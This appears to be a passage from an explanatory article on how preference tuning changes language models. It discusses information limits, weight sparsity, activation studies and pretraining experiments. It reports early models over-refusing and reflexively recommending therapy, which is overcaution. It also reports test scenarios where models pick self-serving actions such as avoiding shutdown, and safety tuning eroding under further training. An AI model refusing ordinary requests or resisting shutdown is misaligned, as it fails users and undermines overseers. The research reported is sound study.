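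Geng and colleagues also proved that this can work in logistic regression, a much simpler setting where a model sorts points into two classes with a straight boundary. Training pushes the student toward the labels of the better teacher and away from those of the worse one. The difference between the teachers points partly toward the right boundary, even if neither teacher is good. In many dimensions, the teachers' mistakes rarely line up with the student's. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student that is already 80% accurate.

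Training a language model to prefer better answers over worse ones doesn't always improve it. Larger gaps in quality helped up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. When the better answers came from a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and the worse ones from a model with 32 or 14 billion, DPO made the student worse, and both answers in these pairs became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

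### Training on the model's own answers moves it less

A model's score on a task can be raised in many ways, some of which change the model more than others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to reach a solution close to the starting model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, using SFT for some models and reinforcement learning for others. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their scores on unrelated benchmarks.

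To see why in the worked example, suppose only the technical and clear explanations count as correct. Reinforcement learning samples from the model, so it can remove the wrong answers and keep the other two in their original ratio of two to one. The divergence is then 1.9 nats. Training on an SFT dataset that contains only clear explanations also makes every answer correct, but it removes the technical ones too, and the divergence is 3.0 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, for a simplified class of models, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model.

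Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and penalises wrong ones. Either difference could produce this result, so Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions to separate their effects.

| Method | Trains on the model's own answers | Learns from wrong answers | Movement from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | Yes | Yes | Smaller |
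| Reinforcement learning on correct answers only | Yes | No | Smaller |
| SFT | No | No | Larger |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Larger |

So the source of the answers mattered, and learning from wrong ones did not. This complicates the explanation of preference tuning, because SimPO, like the related method DPO, trains on a fixed set of pairs. The result may not carry over to DPO, since SimPO's wrong answers came from another model and SimPO has no frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far it moves. But it does suggest that RLHF tends to stay close to the starting model because of sampling, and that comparisons alone don't have this effect.

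The algorithm seems to matter less than the answers it trains on. In a small image-recognition task, Shenfeld and colleagues found the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's outputs. SFT on those labels preserved old abilities even better than reinforcement learning did. All the rewards in these experiments measured correctness, and the language model had only 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for human preferences in the largest models.

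### Where real training departs from the formula

RLHF doesn't usually reach the exact solution. As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, no setting of the network's weights may be able to produce the ideal probabilities. Training may also end long before the model gets close to them. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.001, which would give the clear explanation in the worked example a probability of practically 100%. If every possible answer had a slightly different score, the ideal model would give the same answer to a prompt every time, but their models still gave varied answers.

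With such a small $\beta$, even a divergence of 100 nats incurs a penalty of only 0.1 reward points, a difference that would change a 50% preference to 52.5%. Bai and colleagues write that the penalty might be unnecessary. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly notes that a penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. *DAPO* (2025), which describes reinforcement learning for long mathematical reasoning, drops the penalty altogether because such models move far from their starting point anyway.

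Maximising reward alone would make a model repeat its highest-scoring answers if training reached the exact solution. But a model that stops early and trains on its own samples can keep much of its variety with almost no KL penalty. This weakens one of Korbak and colleagues' arguments, that RLHF succeeds because the KL term prevents such repetition. The formula predicts which answers will become more common better than it predicts exactly how common they will be.

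The formula also treats every prompt separately, so it does not explain why a tuned model follows instructions in prompts that were not used in training. Training averages the objective over a set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update for one prompt changes its answers to many others, including prompts outside that set.

That sharing can also spread unwanted behaviour. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they would recommend therapy if a user expressed the slightest displeasure. To collect data about harmful requests, the team had asked people to choose the more harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply looks like. Refusals and referrals scored well on those prompts and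 were easy to learn. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for helpful answers.

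## What changes in the weights and activations?

A comparison between two answers is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit of information. This limits how much OpenAI's contractors could have taught InstructGPT through their judgements. They ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. If every prompt had nine answers, that makes 1.2 million pairs, but the pairs overlap: anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has already settled A against C. There are $9!$, or 362,880, ways to order nine answers, so without ties one ranking carries at most

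$$\log_2(9!)\approx 18.5\ \text{bits}$$

All the rankings together carry at most 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. The largest InstructGPT has 175 billion weights, almost 290,000 for every bit.

The contractors' disagreements lower the figure further. If they share an underlying opinion but each departs from it at random in 16% of comparisons, two contractors will agree 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did. One comparison then carries only about 0.36 bits of information about the shared opinion.

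The limit on information applies only to the preference judgements, and the model also learns from other sources. InstructGPT's reward model was a pretrained language model, so its scores reflect its pretraining as well as the judgements. The pairs used in DPO often contain answers from other models, and the text of those answers holds far more information than the choice between them.

Demonstrations contain more information for the same reason. Language models typically have a prediction error of about 1 bit per token, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report from the American AI company Thinking Machines. At that rate, memorising LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take up to 750,000 bits, more than all of OpenAI's rankings contain.

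### One reward per answer

In simplified form, the update that reinforcement learning makes for one answer is

$$(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward for comparable answers, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more likely. The gradient depends only on the model and the answer it wrote. Everything the update reveals about what earns a reward is therefore in one number, $r-\bar r$. If the reward is simply right or wrong, Thinking Machines count this as about one bit per answer, however long the answer is.

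In one experiment, a model attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each. Marking each attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit, or about 320,000 bits in total. InstructGPT's training had 256,000 episodes. A reward model's scores are finer than right or wrong, but even with 16 distinguishable levels, or 4 bits per episode, the total is only about a million bits. The true amount may be much lower, because a model learns nothing from a reward that is always the same.

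So little information shouldn't need billions of adjustable weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a way to test this. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. $A$ measures how strongly one pattern is present in the matrix's input, and $B$ adds one fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that strength.

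Rank-1 adapters for every matrix in Llama 3.1 8B have about 3 million parameters, or 0.04% of the model. When Thinking Machines trained the base model on two sets of mathematics problems, with correct answers as the reward, these adapters reached the same peak performance as training all the weights. On a larger and harder set, Qwen3 8B learned almost identically with adapters of different sizes and with full training, and it began to check its work and backtrack under both methods.

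In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, high-rank adapters matched full training, but low-rank ones fell behind after a certain number of steps, apparently because they had run out of capacity. This fits the argument that demonstrations contain more information than rewards do. Thinking Machines did not test human preferences, so its results apply to RLHF only by analogy. The analogy is good for the amount of information, since RLHF also gives each answer a single score.

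### How many weights change?

Ordinary training can change every weight in a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after tuning with seven algorithms, including PPO, DPO and several methods related to DPO. It reported that between 68.5% and 96.0% of weights stayed the same. After SFT, only 6% to 15% did.

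These figures treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$. The appendix gives results for stricter limits too, and the choice matters a great deal for some models:

| Model | Method | Unchanged, limit of 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, limit of 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
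| Mistral 7B (ORPO alpha) | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The last model, which appears only in the appendix, falls well below the minimum of 68.5% given in the main text. A fair summary is therefore that preference tuning leaves between half and nearly nine-tenths of the stored weights unchanged.

Almost every matrix in every layer has some changed weights, and the changes are nearly full-rank, so a LoRA adapter would need close to its maximum rank to reproduce them exactly. This doesn't contradict the rank-1 results, because training can use many dimensions without needing them. Removing small changes can also raise the rank. For example, a square matrix filled with equal nonzero numbers has rank 1, but setting everything outside its diagonal to zero gives it full rank.

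Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights had mattered. They ran DPO on Tülu 3 8B, noted which weights had changed, and ran it again from the same start with all the others frozen. The second model averaged 41.9 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 40.3 for the first, which suggests that freezing the other weights did no harm. The two models had the same values for 94% of their weights, and all their weights matched to within $10^{-4}$. The match to within $10^{-4}$ proves little, because over 80% of the weights in the released DPO model had moved by less than $10^{-5}$.

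A developer can't save compute this way, because finding the right weights took a complete training run. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, chose the weights in advance. They measured how sensitive the probabilities of a model's own answers were to each weight:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

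A weight's diagonal Fisher information is small when changing the weight slightly would hardly affect the model's answers. It doesn't depend on the reward. In reinforcement learning on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, training only the 0.1% of weights with the highest Fisher information gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training the top 5% gave 99%. Training random sets of the same size did much worse.

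The use of comparisons does not explain why so few weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found that only about 7% of weights were unchanged after DPO on answers unlike those the model would write itself, compared with 91% after SFT on a model's own successful answers. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that training on a model's own answers changes its behaviour less.

### Rounding hides small updates

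Most of these models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight, so rounding usually erases an update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight.

A weight of 0.02 stored in 16 bits changes only after it moves by about 0.00008. Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO run had a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, and the usual optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. The weight would therefore need more than 150 steps in the same direction to show any change. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, where small movements can add up, but the published 16-bit model doesn't show them if their total stays below the threshold.

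Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect during reinforcement learning on mathematics. About 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same. They attribute this mainly to the learning rate. Reinforcement learning usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT to remain stable, which would explain much of the contrast between the two.

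Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that most of the apparent sparsity vanished when they raised the learning rate. They also report that it mostly vanished in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments when weights were stored in 32 bits, though performance on the task did not improve. There is less evidence for DPO itself, but *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that rounding suppresses part of its updates in a small Llama model, and that 32-bit updates can change every weight. So most of the weights that appeared unchanged did receive updates during training, but the updates were too small to alter the stored values.

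Zhu and colleagues think precision is only part of the explanation, and conclude that the structure formed in pretraining also steers later updates. They compared five models that other teams had trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms, and found that many of the same weights had changed. These tended not to be the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions, meaning the directions in which it amplifies its input most. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B models tuned with DPO and SimPO, and the strongest directions in those models barely rotated.

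In one test, researchers rotated some of the weight matrices in a Qwen3 model without changing its outputs. In those layers, the overlap between the weights changed in separate training runs fell to the level expected by chance. But rotation also changes which individual weights are small, and changes to small weights are the ones that survive rounding. Rounding alone could therefore explain some of the overlap and why it fell after rotation.

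Separate training runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared models trained separately with reinforcement learning and found that their updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, even for the same task. A pretrained model may therefore have weights that are easy to change, but the evidence doesn't show that it contains a ready-made assistant circuit that tuning switches on.

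### Does a small update mean a shallow change?

A small update can have a large effect, so this evidence doesn't show that preference tuning changes a model only superficially.

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so changing one weight can affect every answer. For example, adding a single number to the score of the token that ends an answer would make all answers shorter or longer. One bit of information is enough to specify whether a model that knows English and French should always reply in French.

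Conversely, in the rotation experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed practically every weight in the rotated matrices without altering a single output. SFT also changes most of a model's stored weights, yet Zhou and colleagues used it to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the share of changed weights measured depth, SFT would be deeper than preference tuning. Yet preference tuning changed the model enough that contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's.

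A better test of how deep the change goes is whether tuning creates new mechanisms or changes how the model uses existing ones. To find out, researchers have to examine activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text, and intervene on them.

### Tuning can leave the old components in place

Most language models are transformers, in which attention heads and feed-forward layers each add a vector to a shared running state called the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the final state, so one component can make a token more likely while others make it less likely.

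In the 2024 paper *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee and colleagues used this structure to study how DPO makes a model less toxic. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they located vectors in the feed-forward layers that pushed predictions towards insults and swear words. Subtracting these vectors made the text less toxic, which confirmed their role. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Training hardly changed the vectors, but small changes across the network shifted the residual stream so that it activated them less. Toxicity returned when the researchers activated the vectors again, which showed that DPO had bypassed an ability from pretraining without removing it.

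Samyak Jain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023 with small networks trained on artificial tasks, where they knew exactly which abilities a network had learned. Fine-tuning rarely removed an ability and usually added a "wrapper", a small change that determined when the network used the ability. In some cases, removing a few neurons restored an ability that seemed lost. These networks were far simpler than an assistant, and the fine-tuning didn't use preferences, so the study shows that such a wrapper can form but doesn't show that RLHF always produces one. More generally, a little further training can weaken the behaviour that tuning has produced.

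Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, looked for opposing components in larger models. In one test, they gave the model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in pretraining, and the right answer was the one that followed the passage. For each of 300 questions, they removed the output of one attention layer at a time from Llama 3 8B and measured how the model's preference for the right answer changed. For 283 of the questions, at least one layer clearly increased that preference and at least one clearly reduced it.

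They repeated the measurements on a version trained with DPO. DPO had changed a layer's effect by an average of 1.00 on the scale of token scores, enough to multiply the odds between two tokens by 2.7. The effects of eight of the 32 layers had reversed direction, but 11 layers still worked against the preferred answer on average.

The opposition was much less common when the model had to continue film reviews with a particular sentiment. Only 28 of 300 inputs showed clear effects in both directions, though the scores and thresholds differ between tasks.

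Next, Zhang, Guo and colleagues used these maps to control models without changing any weights. They trained between 256 and 16,384 numbers to alter the activations at a few places in the network, using preference pairs and a loss like DPO's. The table shows the results of altering activations throughout the prompt and the answer.

| Model | Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Altered activations only |
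|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Summary preferred to a human's | 44.4% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| LION Llama 3 8B | Summary preferred to a human's | 71.4% | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Answer from the passage appears | 59.4% | 88.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | Answer from the passage appears | 39.3% | 79.3% | 83.0% |

A few thousand numbers can therefore produce much of DPO's effect on a narrow preference, but they don't reproduce everything DPO does. On Llama 3, the altered model mentioned the right answer 82% of the time but never gave it on its own, as the stricter version of the test requires. The DPO-trained model did so for 44% of questions. Altering only the activations for the prompt raised the altered model's score on the stricter test from zero to 65%, so the outcome depends heavily on where and when the intervention happens.

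The maps helped in choosing where to intervene. In four tests, they did better than all the random selections, though an older method beat them in one. The table is not a controlled comparison of methods, because the DPO models were existing releases trained with different data and compute. All the models had been through SFT or instruction tuning, so the experiments show that the ability to give the preferred answers existed before DPO, but not that it already existed at the end of pretraining.

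### Is the assistant already in the base model?

For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues had several open chat models play hundreds of characters and recorded the average activations for each character. These activations varied most along a direction running from fantastical or mystical figures to helpful professionals, with the models' default assistant near the professional end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the direction from the average character to the default assistant.

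Interventions confirmed that the axis influences behaviour. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, while keeping activations within their normal range reduced harmful answers to prompts that relied on a persona. In base models, moving activations towards the assistant end produced text in the voice of helpful human professionals such as consultants and coaches. Much of the assistant persona therefore seems to come from pretraining, with post-training making it the default. The chat models had gone through all their developers' post-training, so the study can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

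Measuring a direction chosen in advance can't show what else has changed. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues searched more broadly using a crosscoder, a small network trained to describe the activations of two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has one vector for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base model's vector is close to zero, the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

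They applied this to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and found that the standard training method makes too many features look new. It can shrink a feature's base vector to zero even when the base model uses the feature, or split one shared feature into two that look separate. When they used a better training method, they found that many of the features that had looked new were shared by both models.

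Some features remained specific to the chat model, including those for refusals, false information in a question, and questions about the model itself. Many were most active on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. To test whether the chat-specific features affected predictions, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. The predictions moved closer to those the chat model made from its own activations. Unlike the toxic vectors in GPT-2 or the assistant axis, these features had no clear counterpart in the base model at the layer they examined, although they may still combine information that the base model represents in other ways.

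## How far does pretraining decide what tuning can do?

The toxic vectors in GPT-2 and the assistant axis suggest that tuning works largely with what the network learned in pretraining. If so, changing the pretraining data should change the tuned model, even when the tuning stays the same. Testing this requires pretraining several models from scratch, so researchers have used models much smaller than commercial ones.

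### Feedback from the start of pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, using a method called conditional training. A classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The models still learned from offensive sentences, but as examples of bad text. To generate text, the researchers prompted the models with the "good" marker.

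The same classifier scored how likely the models' output was to be toxic. An ordinary model averaged 0.0141, and a model with conditional training averaged 0.0011. Deleting the worst documents also helped, but it noticeably reduced the model's general abilities on two of the three tasks in the study.

The researchers then took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the training text and switched them to conditional training for the rest. On the task of not leaking personal information, such as email addresses, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half, and 0.0023 for the last tenth. Even a tenth of training is a far larger share than preference tuning usually uses.

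The model with feedback throughout also saw ten times as many labelled tokens as the model with feedback only for the last tenth of training, so its advantage could come from the amount of feedback rather than its timing. The late training was supervised, because Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out when the results were not competitive. They also didn't give all the models the same assistant training afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether an early advantage survives it.

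### Documents about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* applies identical tuning to four models trained on different data. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had ordinary data. For another, the team filtered out text about AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. For the last two, the team added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

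The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned: it would serve an AI's own ends, for example by helping it avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
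|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI. The gap between them was 36 points before tuning and 25 points after.

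However, the tuning was not aimed at this test, since its safety examples mainly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power. The added documents also contained more text than the SFT stage, 5.5 billion tokens compared with about 4 billion. Training on them took about 200 GPU-hours (1% of a 20,000 GPU-hour pretraining run), while a DPO run took 30 GPU-hours on faster chips. DPO on pairs about shutdown and deception might have closed much more of the gap.

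The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI gives another reason to doubt that pretraining settles the outcome. It was the worst of the four before tuning, but afterwards it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. One explanation in the paper is that early examples of bad behaviour make that behaviour easier for later tuning to target. However, other ways of adding such documents left the tuned models more misaligned.

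### First-person reflections

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added text in the voice of the intended assistant to the pretraining data. They selected about 10% of the training documents, with equal amounts of harmful and harmless text. Another language model then wrote a short first-person reflection on each document, guided by a list of values called a constitution. These reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training mix.

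The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. It then gave them all the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, with answers in the same voice as the reflections, and no preference tuning. The table shows how many percentage points better models did with reflections throughout pretraining than with none.

| Test | 3B, before SFT | 3B, after SFT | 1.7B, after SFT |
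|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the action that follows the constitution | 2.8 | 11.5 | 11 |
| Avoiding risky actions in moral dilemmas | 2.8 | 18.2 | 2.2 |

For the larger model, most of the advantage appeared only after tuning, though the growth in the gap is approximate because the questions had a different format before and after SFT. Testing only the base model would have shown little difference on the constitution questions, where the 2.8-point gap could easily be chance.

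Another experiment shows more directly that tuning can draw on something learned in pretraining. The SFT answers often cited articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited it, tuned on the rest, and tested prompts where the article applied. On average, the model with reflections still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after the full SFT, while the model without reflections never cited it.

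The tuning also had to match the pretraining. When the researchers used ordinary answers to the same SFT prompts, the extra benefit in the moral dilemmas did not appear. Pretraining made the values available, but the SFT data determined whether the assistant used them.

Timing also mattered in the dilemmas. A model that received the reflections only at the end of pretraining did no better in them than a model without reflections, although it learned from exactly the same set of tokens as the model that had reflections throughout. But it resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least as well as the model with reflections throughout. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, adding documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. The two projects used different documents and tests, so it isn't clear why they disagree.

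Minder and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Raising the share of safety examples in SFT from 0 to 60% had little effect on either test in the table, but the number of conversations stayed at 300,000, and the safety examples concerned harmful requests, not moral dilemmas. Preference tuning on the dilemmas themselves would be a stronger test. The published confidence intervals also don't include the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

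### Removing a subject from pretraining

Kyle O'Brien and colleagues took the opposite approach in the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, filtering a hazardous area of biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew little about the removed subject but did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated ones. When the researchers deliberately trained them on the subject, the filtered models gained the knowledge much more slowly than models that had learned it in pretraining and received safeguards afterwards. They could still use information about the subject when a prompt supplied it. The project's unfiltered model, pretrained on 500 billion tokens, was the starting point for the model with ordinary data in *Alignment Pretraining*.

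This is better evidence of a limit than the experiments on behaviour, because the researchers tried hard to restore what was missing. Preference judgements alone carry too little information to teach a specialised subject. All of OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT contain at most 76 kilobytes.

Filtering pretraining data to remove a behaviour is harder than filtering it to remove facts. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out text about AI, but the base model still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the covered situations. Ordinary text about people contains plenty of deception and self-interest, which a model can probably apply to an AI character. It would have much more trouble working out the details of a technical subject it has never read about.

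### How much pretraining does reinforcement learning need?

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tuned models that had not finished pretraining. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy using verifiable-reward RL, with and without SFT first, until its scores stopped improving.

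After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the base model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, with eight worked examples in the prompt. In a successful run, RL without SFT raised this to about 18%. But with other random seeds, RL on copies of the model saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens sometimes brought little improvement. In one failed run, the reward on the training problems rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, so a developer could not have detected the failure from that reward alone.

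After 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, RL alone did about as well on GSM8K as SFT followed by RL, when SFT used one worked solution per problem. Ten billion tokens is well short of the full pretraining run and of the roughly 20 billion that a common rule gives for a model of this size.

The early success is less surprising given how many answers the model wrote during RL, 32 for each problem. If each answer has a 2% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer is

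$$1-0.98^{32}\approx 48\%$$

so nearly half the problems would give the model a success to learn from. The real figure was probably different, since problems vary in difficulty and the prompts in RL did not include the eight worked examples. But a low success rate can clearly be enough.

On the harder problems in MATH, RL alone remained behind SFT followed by RL throughout pretraining. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies:

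- **A larger model:** They pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. The base model was better, but RL did not improve it by more than it had improved the smaller one.
- **More mathematics:** They added about 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining. RL then brought a much larger gain and matched SFT.

The second result shows that pretraining data can determine how much RL achieves. But some of the added text was solutions to MATH-style problems, so it prepared the model for this test as well as for mathematics in general.

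More sampling did not make up for weak pretraining. In a separate experiment on GSM8K-style problems, generating 64 answers per problem instead of 5 made better use of each problem but led to similar final scores. How often a copy of the base model found a correct answer in several attempts before RL was a better predictor of its final score, and higher rates generally went with higher scores.

These thresholds apply to rewards from a checker, which gives two wrong answers almost the same score. A reward model can still give a higher score to the better of two bad answers, so preference tuning might begin to work earlier, though the experiment does not test this.

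### Do tuned models drift back?

Pretraining could also limit tuning by making its effects short-lived. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when trained further, a tendency they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. A text to which a model gives probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well can compress it well. Suppose one model has to compress three datasets: a large one from pretraining, a small one from tuning, and a still smaller one from later training. Because the model's capacity is limited, overall compression is best when the largest dataset takes priority. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that invests in its big city before its villages.

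Let $k$ be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the tuning data, and let $l$ be the size of the new data divided by the size of the tuning data. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the pretraining and tuning data, the central theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

when $k$ is very large and $l$ is very small. The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". As new data comes in, the model gets worse at the tuning data about $k$ times as fast as it gets worse at the pretraining data. For GPT-3 and OpenAI's demonstrations, which contained at most 27 million tokens, $k$ would be over 11,000.

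The factor $k$ must come from the theorem's other assumptions, such as that a few answers in each dataset account for most of its probability, because the dataset sizes alone do not produce it. Suppose the pretraining, tuning and new datasets have no text in common and their sizes are 1,000, 1 and 0.1. The ideal model of the mixture gives each text its probability within its own dataset, multiplied by that dataset's share of the total. Adding the new data increases the total from 1,001 to 1,001.1, which shrinks the pretraining and tuning shares by the same proportion. Compression therefore gets worse by the same tiny amount for both datasets, not 1,000 times faster for the tuning data.

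The theorem also ignores the order of training, because it treats the model as if it learned all the data together. But order matters in practice. Minder and colleagues' models with early reflections behaved differently from those with late reflections, even though both learned from the same tokens.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Ji and colleagues report that, in models of several types and sizes, further training made the tuned behaviour decline rapidly at first, then much more slowly once the model was close to its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The slowdown alone is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining, since any score falls more slowly as it nears its floor, so the speed of the initial decline matters more.

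Minder and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained their tuned models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Reflections throughout pretraining gave no clear protection, although those models kept their lead in the dilemmas and on the constitution. When the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data, the rate stayed at about 2%.

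The effects of tuning can fade quickly, but a small amount of the original data can preserve them. Elasticity limits how long tuned behaviour lasts under further training, but it isn't evidence that tuning can't produce that behaviour.

### From small models to large ones

To show that pretraining sets a limit, researchers have to tune a model as far as they can and find that it still falls short. Bansal and colleagues came close to this by training until scores stopped rising, and O'Brien and colleagues by training on the subject missing from pretraining. Both studies concern knowledge or skill. Most of the experiments on values and conduct used a fixed amount of tuning, so they show that suitable pretraining helps, but not that more or better-targeted tuning would have failed.

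The models were also small. Each pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about a fiftieth of the GPU-hours used to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. Experiments of this size can show that pretraining data sometimes changes the result of identical tuning, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect will be in a bigger model. Minder and colleagues found almost no benefit in the moral dilemmas at 1.7 billion parameters but an 18-point benefit at 3 billion, while the benefit on the constitution questions hardly changed. The larger model also saw five times as much text, so we can't tell whether size or data made the difference, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

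Ji and colleagues found that elasticity increases with model size, which suggests that pretraining may influence large models more strongly. But large developers also tune their models much more. Minder and colleagues note that some now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. None of the experiments on values and conduct tested tuning at that scale.

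## Does tuning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it suggested that RLHF "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that tuning could teach the model little compared with pretraining, because it used less than 2% as much compute and data. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to use an ability it already has.

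InstructGPT's answers to requests unlike its tuning data support the idea that tuning brings out existing abilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that over 96% of the data was in English and very little of it was code. Yet InstructGPT reliably answered questions about code and could follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. A handful of French prompts can't teach a model French, so InstructGPT must have learned the language in pretraining, and tuning taught it to carry out requests in French.

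### A little compute can teach new facts

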